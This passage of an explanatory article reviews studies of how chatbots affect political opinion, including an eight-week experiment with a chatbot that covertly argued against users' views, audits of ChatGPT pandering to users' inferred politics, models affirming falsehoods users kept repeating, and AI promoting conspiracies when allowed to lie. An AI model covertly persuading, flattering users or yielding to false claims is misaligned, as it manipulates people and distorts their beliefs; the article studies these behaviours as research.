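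Zu attributes the lack of argument to the lack of an audience. People who post about politics on social media can win approval, build a reputation or rally others, but when they are alone with a chatbot, they get an explanation or a draft letter instead.

Opinion was far more common in the chats that people had made public, making up 25.0% of political messages. This fits Zu's explanation, but most people probably decide to share a chat only after seeing how it went. If opinionated chats are more fun to share, the public collection would contain more of them even if nobody wrote for an audience.

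Private conversations with chatbots can be partisan too. Zu compared American conversations just before and just after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump. Afterwards, Americans' political messages were more likely to state an opinion and were more emotional and extreme. Conversations in other countries showed no similar change. Evidently, people can bring their loyalties to a chatbot when something important has just happened to their side, which is also when many political arguments begin.

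### The missing experiment

A direct test would vary the source and timing of the evidence separately. Participants would read about an unfamiliar ballot measure and later argue for or against it, with the side chosen at random. Everyone would also read evidence against their assigned side, half before learning which side that was and half after. In each group, half would get the evidence from a chatbot and half from a participant who holds the opposite view. Everyone would then argue with a human opponent and afterwards privately rate the measure again.

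The passage would have to be identical in every case. Researchers could do this without deceiving anyone by writing the passage themselves and having real participants and a real chatbot send it. They would also need to keep all the exchanges private. If the human sent the passage in a public thread and the chatbot sent it in a private window, researchers couldn't tell whether the source or the audience had caused any difference in the results.

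Suppose the final ratings had moved towards the evidence by these invented amounts, in points out of 100:

| Source of the evidence | Read before taking a side | Read after taking a side | Lost by reading it late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Human opponent | 8 | 3 | 5 |

The first-contact hypothesis compares reading the evidence early from a chatbot (9 points) with reading it late from an opponent (3 points). A difference of 6 points would support the hypothesis, but an experiment with only those two groups could not explain the difference. With all four groups, we can see that reading late lowers the result by 5 points when the evidence comes from an opponent and by 2 points when it comes from a chatbot. The 3-point difference between those losses is the interaction, which measures how far a chatbot makes up for the evidence arriving late. If the interaction were zero, source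 and timing would work independently, and people could get the full benefit of reading early even if they read the evidence in a newspaper.

Detecting an interaction takes many participants. With a standard deviation of 32 points, the 3-point interaction in the example is about 0.1 standard deviations. If σ is the standard deviation of the ratings and each of the four groups has n people, the average of one group has a variance of σ²/n. The interaction combines four such averages, so its variance is 4σ²/n and its standard error is 2σ/√n.

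Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. For that, the effect has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times its standard error:

2.8 × 2σ/√n = 0.1σ

√n = 56

n = 3,136

Four groups of 3,136 make 12,544 people. The two-group comparison would need only about 900, or 450 per group, to detect a difference of 6 points (about 0.19 standard deviations). It may be sensible to run that comparison first, to check that there is a difference to explain.

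Researchers could also reduce the number of participants needed by accounting for people's initial opinions. In Little and Nunnari's second study, a statistical model that included those opinions explained 69% of the variation in final support. If the same held here, 31% of the variation would remain unexplained, and about 3,900 people would be enough. However, asking for people's opinions just before showing them the evidence might make them take a side. Researchers could ask a week earlier, but those answers would probably predict the final ones less well, so the reduction would be smaller.

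On the other hand, 0.1 standard deviations may be too optimistic. Learning their side early moved Little and Nunnari's participants by only about 0.07 standard deviations. If reading the passage late reduces its effect by that much with a human opponent and not at all with a chatbot, the interaction is also 0.07, and the experiment would need roughly 6,000 people per group without the adjustment for initial opinions. Real opponents may have a larger effect because they can be hostile. Researchers could test this by having some opponents send a rude message before the passage, but they would then need chatbots that do the same.

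Part of the test might be possible with existing tools. University of Chicago's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes CivicChats, a chatbot for discussing ballot measures in which people can record a position and update it as they go. Its developers have begun a preregistered study comparing three styles of chatbot with alternatives that don't use one. If they also randomly assigned people to record a position either before or after the conversation, they could measure the effect of timing with a chatbot, though not with a human opponent.

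## What chatbots do to political views in ordinary use

Even in experiments where people could question a chatbot freely, researchers told them which ballot measure or topic to ask about. Outside a study, people decide whether to discuss politics at all, and many use a chatbot only for tasks like fixing a spreadsheet or planning a meal. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much a persuasive chatbot can change political views under those conditions.

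### Eight weeks of covert argument

The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary version of the chatbot without the covert persuasion. The third also used the ordinary version, and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

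Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

If the groups were equally large, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations, or less after adjusting for people's initial views. The covert effect could therefore be zero or as large as 0.12, which is still only a third of the effect of one open conversation.

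Users did not receive a fixed amount of persuasion, because the chatbot argued only when they gave it an opportunity, and they probably did so rarely. Zu found political content in 3.9% of recorded conversations. At that rate, someone who talks to a chatbot twice a day would have four or five conversations with any political content in eight weeks, and most of those would have nothing to do with one particular economic policy.

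The small average effect could mean that few people encountered the covert arguments, or that everyone did and hardly anyone was moved. If a covert argument worked exactly as well as the open conversation but only one person in ten encountered one, the average effect would be 0.036 standard deviations, almost exactly what the researchers found. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what happens when people use such a chatbot as they please, but much weaker evidence that covert arguments are unpersuasive.

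Timing may also have favoured the open conversation. It came at the end, when some of the covert arguments were already weeks old, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effects of AI persuasion fade.

Secrecy itself probably explains little of the difference. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot discussed conspiracy theories with people who believed them. Belief fell by 9.1 points when participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and by 11.6 points when the AI had no instruction to persuade and just provided relevant facts and counterarguments. Neither result was clearly different from the standard persuasive chatbot's. The effect was much weaker only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. But secrecy can limit how much evidence a chatbot presents. If someone asks for help with a tax form,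 the chatbot can't spend ten minutes on tax policy without making its purpose obvious.

### Getting attention and changing minds

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. A person first has to receive a message and then has to accept it. In its simplest form:

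average effect = share of people who receive the message × effect on those who receive it

In most AI persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot, so nearly everyone does. These experiments can accurately measure how much the conversation changes people's views, but not how many people a chatbot would reach in ordinary use. If a chatbot moves the people who talk to it by 13 points and one person in 50 talks to it, the average change in the population is about a quarter of a point.

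Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. That seems right for people who rarely discuss politics with a chatbot. It applies less well to someone who asks a chatbot how to vote, since that person is already paying the attention that a campaign would have to work to get. The conclusion also depends on chatbots waiting for politics to come up. A company could design one to raise the subject itself, although this might annoy users and drive them away.

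A shift of 1 percentage point could still decide a close vote if a company's chatbot argued for the same side with everyone. If an electorate were evenly split on a referendum and every voter used that chatbot, converting 1% of its side's opponents would make the result 50.5% to 49.5%. The covert chatbot in the experiment argued against whatever each person believed, so many of its effects would have cancelled out across the population.

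### How a user's politics reaches the answer

Many people use chatbots that store information about them, while few are likely to use one that secretly argues against them. A chatbot that is not set up to favour a party can still give partisan answers if it infers the user's politics from the wording of a question, an argument in the same conversation or stored information about earlier conversations. Shifting answers towards the user's apparent politics is called pandering.

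In the last days before the 2026 midterms, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy looked for the effect of stored information by auditing 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races (*What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). Participants first told the researchers about their politics, which the researchers did not share with ChatGPT. They then installed a browser extension that sent ChatGPT a set of questions from their own accounts. One question was where Ohio's Senate candidates stood on corporate corruption. Another began "I care most about my cost of living" and asked whom to vote for in Texas.

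The extension sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so a difference between one answer with memory and one without could be chance. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the partisan slant of every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They were not told whether memory had been on.

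Even without memory, two answers differed somewhat in slant. The difference between an answer with memory and one without was 0.12 standard deviations larger, or about 0.1 points on the judges' seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's side. If the shift was equally large for both parties, memory widened the gap between the answers given to a typical Democrat and a typical Republican by less than 0.2 points.

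When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT almost never told people how to vote. The judges found 2 outright recommendations in 576 answers. The answers also did not differ substantially in tone or in the sources they used. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized. Users would find this hard to notice because they see only their own version.

CITP warns that these preliminary numbers may change. The audit may also have missed some pandering. Even with memory off, a chatbot can often see the user's name and approximate location, so the comparison answers may have been slightly personalized too. Political scientists also wrote the questions, so users could not reveal their politics through their own wording.

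*AI Pandering* (2026) reports much larger effects when simulated users revealed their political outlook without naming an ideology. Language models played users with different politics and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok over several turns. The researchers measured how far the chatbots agreed with the personas and validated their views, how confident the chatbots were about the same facts, and which news sources they recommended.

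The chatbots' responses varied with the persona's apparent politics. The chatbots moved towards the persona's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They began pandering early and did so most with extreme personas. In some conversations, the chatbot also encouraged political action.

Unlike the other study, CITP found no substantial difference in the sources ChatGPT used. The results may differ because the personas had a whole conversation in which to reveal their views, or because ChatGPT had changed by November. A language model playing a partisan may also express its views more often and more consistently than a real partisan, who might only ask a practical question, such as when the polls close. The 60% to 90% share therefore measures how chatbots respond to persistent political signals, not how often ordinary users receive a flattering answer.

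### When the chatbot changes its mind

Users can also push a chatbot into agreeing with them. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a test of seven language models in which the user kept repeating a false statement, such as that a square has five sides. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of replies affirmed the falsehood, and some models went back and forth between accepting and rejecting it. Models might give in more often on political questions, where the right answer is usually less clear.

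These three studies measure what chatbots write and don't show whether anybody believed it. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, measured both sides of the conversation. They recruited 266 Americans to each consider one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some spent at least ten minutes debating GPT-4o, which was instructed to take the opposite view. For half of the debaters, GPT-4o also had personal information such as their age, occupation and initial opinion. A control group read a statement against their view and could search the web.

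After each debate, the researchers had GPT-4o rate its own agreement with the topic in light of the conversation. The average changes, on a five-point scale, were:

| Group | Change in the person's rating | Change in the model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Written statement | 0.75 | 0 (fixed text) |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Chatbot with personal information | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The debates moved people only 0.12 to 0.18 points more than the written statement did, and the published figures imply margins of error of about 0.35. These averages count movement in either direction, so someone who became more stubborn counts the same as someone who was persuaded. In 89 of the 166 debates, the gap between the two sides narrowed mainly because the model moved, while in only 36 it narrowed mainly because the person did.

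Personal information seemed to make GPT-4o more flexible, but the difference between 1.19 and 1.48 could be due to chance. Participants did not find the personalized version significantly more sycophantic. Both people and the model were most likely to shift after the person told a personal story.

The difference between how little the participants moved and how far GPT-4o did may mean less than it seems to. The participants held real opinions, whereas GPT-4o had been assigned one that strongly favoured one side. It had little room to move except towards the participant, and it may partly have drifted back to the balanced answer it would normally give. To separate this drift from the effect of disagreement, researchers would need to have GPT-4o talk for equally long with people who did not disagree with it. Whatever the reason, a user who argues with a chatbot for ten minutes may still find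 that it has mostly come round to their view.

Group identity can therefore still affect the conversation. A partisan may listen politely to a chatbot but keep objecting, and the chatbot may then offer less of the opposing evidence that would have changed their mind. Researchers prevent this when they tell a chatbot to hold its position, which is another reason to expect weaker effects in ordinary use.

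### The dispute over real-world influence

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), the economist and blogger Karthik Tadepalli says he thinks the laboratory results have not carried over to politics at all. He notes that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost heavily. If their advertisements had caused a late swing, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points.

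This is weak evidence about chatbots. Unlike a chatbot, an advertisement made with AI can't answer a viewer's objections. Republicans might also have lost by more without the advertisements. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and an error of four points could easily hide an AI effect of a few tenths of a point in either direction.

Tadepalli's figures on text messages are more informative because they concern actual conversations. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns experimenting with AI texting to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. In one campaign that Tadepalli cites, 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Even if everyone who replied moved by 13 points, as people did in the contest with the debaters, the average shift across all targeted voters would be about 0.2 points.

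Foreign influence campaigns have also had trouble finding an audience. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on such campaigns scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, reaches a milder conclusion in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). He accepts that AI can persuade but calls this the easy part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

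Both writers' points about attention are well supported. Tadepalli is less convincing when he suggests that people who agree to take part in such studies don't hold their beliefs very strongly, because chatbots have shifted people's most extreme views and their preferences about whom to vote for in a national election.

A campaign may also care more about the cost of each persuaded voter than about how many people ignore its chatbot. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. These figures include the cost of reaching people. At those rates, a million dollars would persuade 10,000 voters by traditional methods and between about 13,000 and 21,000 with chatbots. That is a useful saving, but far from the overwhelming power that people sometimes fear. The saving is limited because chatbots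 make the conversation itself cheap but don't make it much cheaper to get someone to start one.

### From changed opinions to actions

A changed answer in a survey matters less if people never act on it. The best evidence that people sometimes do act on it comes from the charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence out of a possible £1.

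It does not answer Tadepalli's objection, though, because the donors were a captive audience, like the participants in any other study. They could also give immediately, whereas to turn out for a candidate, a person has to remember the conversation days later and go to some trouble. The effect had also worn off by the follow-up months later.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, looked at whether people would pass on what an AI had told them. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could raise belief as well as lower it. But when participants wrote mock social media posts, arguments against the theory had a large positive effect on the posts, while arguments for it had little effect. People may be more careful about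 what they say in public than about what they believe. If so, a chatbot could mislead many users without producing much visible misinformation. However, because the posts were not real, participants did not risk embarrassing themselves in front of friends.

Chatbots might also affect politics without changing anyone's mind, by encouraging people to act on views they already hold. For example, a gun-rights supporter who never attends meetings might go to one because a chatbot suggested it. Some chatbots in *AI Pandering* gave this kind of encouragement, but the personas they talked to were language models, so the study doesn't show whether people would act on it.

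### A shared source or a flattering one

If millions of people with different politics consult the same few chatbots, their beliefs about facts could move closer together, or further apart if each chatbot tells its users what they want to hear.

Suppose one voter thinks there is a 30% chance that a gun law reduces crime, and another thinks there is a 70% chance. Both ask a chatbot, and both treat its answer as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. If it tells both that the law works, they end up at about 56% and 87.5%, and the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to about 31. If it instead agrees with whichever way each was leaning, they end up at 12.5% and 87.5%, and the gap grows to 75 points.

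A fair reader who knew that the chatbot was pandering would not change their view at all. The chatbot would agree with them whether or not the law worked, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1. A human opponent's concession is some evidence that one's argument was good, but a concession from a chatbot that would give way to almost anyone is much weaker evidence. Pandering is therefore most likely to mislead people when they don't notice it, and the slant CITP found was subtle.

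Reasonable evidence suggests that a chatbot can bring people closer to the facts. In *Just the Facts*, an AI that was not trying to persuade anyone reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points, and a version that wrote about half as many words as usual was not clearly less effective. This is encouraging because ordinary answers are often brief and not meant to persuade. British adults who researched political topics with a chatbot also became more accurate, though no more so than those who used a search engine. An AI can also narrow gaps in opinion, as Walter found with liberals and conservatives who discussed aid to Ukraine, but Walter notes that this was an online experiment, not a field test.

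A shared source could also bring people together around something false. When Costello and colleagues allowed the AI to lie, true claims had no consistent advantage over false ones. Participants whose AI promoted conspiracies rated it as more informative and collaborative than did those whose AI argued against conspiracies, and they came away trusting AI more. Telling the AI to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Corrections afterwards also reversed the damage. Whether a shared source helps therefore depends heavily on how its makers set it up.

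The evidence that flattery widens gaps is weaker, because it mostly concerns the chatbots' answers rather than people's views. One experiment that measured views suggests otherwise. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers instructed an AI to either strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, and the researchers found no sign that the AI could make them more confident.

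Flattery can still do harm. People who are already confident can't become much more confident, but Costello and colleagues selected people who were unsure and found that an AI could push them in either direction. Flattery may therefore have the most effect on people with weak leanings, by turning a vague suspicion into a belief. People with firm views are less likely to become more extreme, but they may miss evidence that would have made them less certain.

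The eight-week experiment suggests that such effects would be slow. Deliberate argument on one policy moved people by about 1 percentage point, so a slant of a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale seems unlikely to do much more in the same time. But pandering can affect the answer to every political question a person asks for as long as they use the chatbot, and they may use it longer because it agrees with them. Researchers could measure this directly by randomly switching people's chatbot memory on or off for several months and comparing both their beliefs and the answers they receive.
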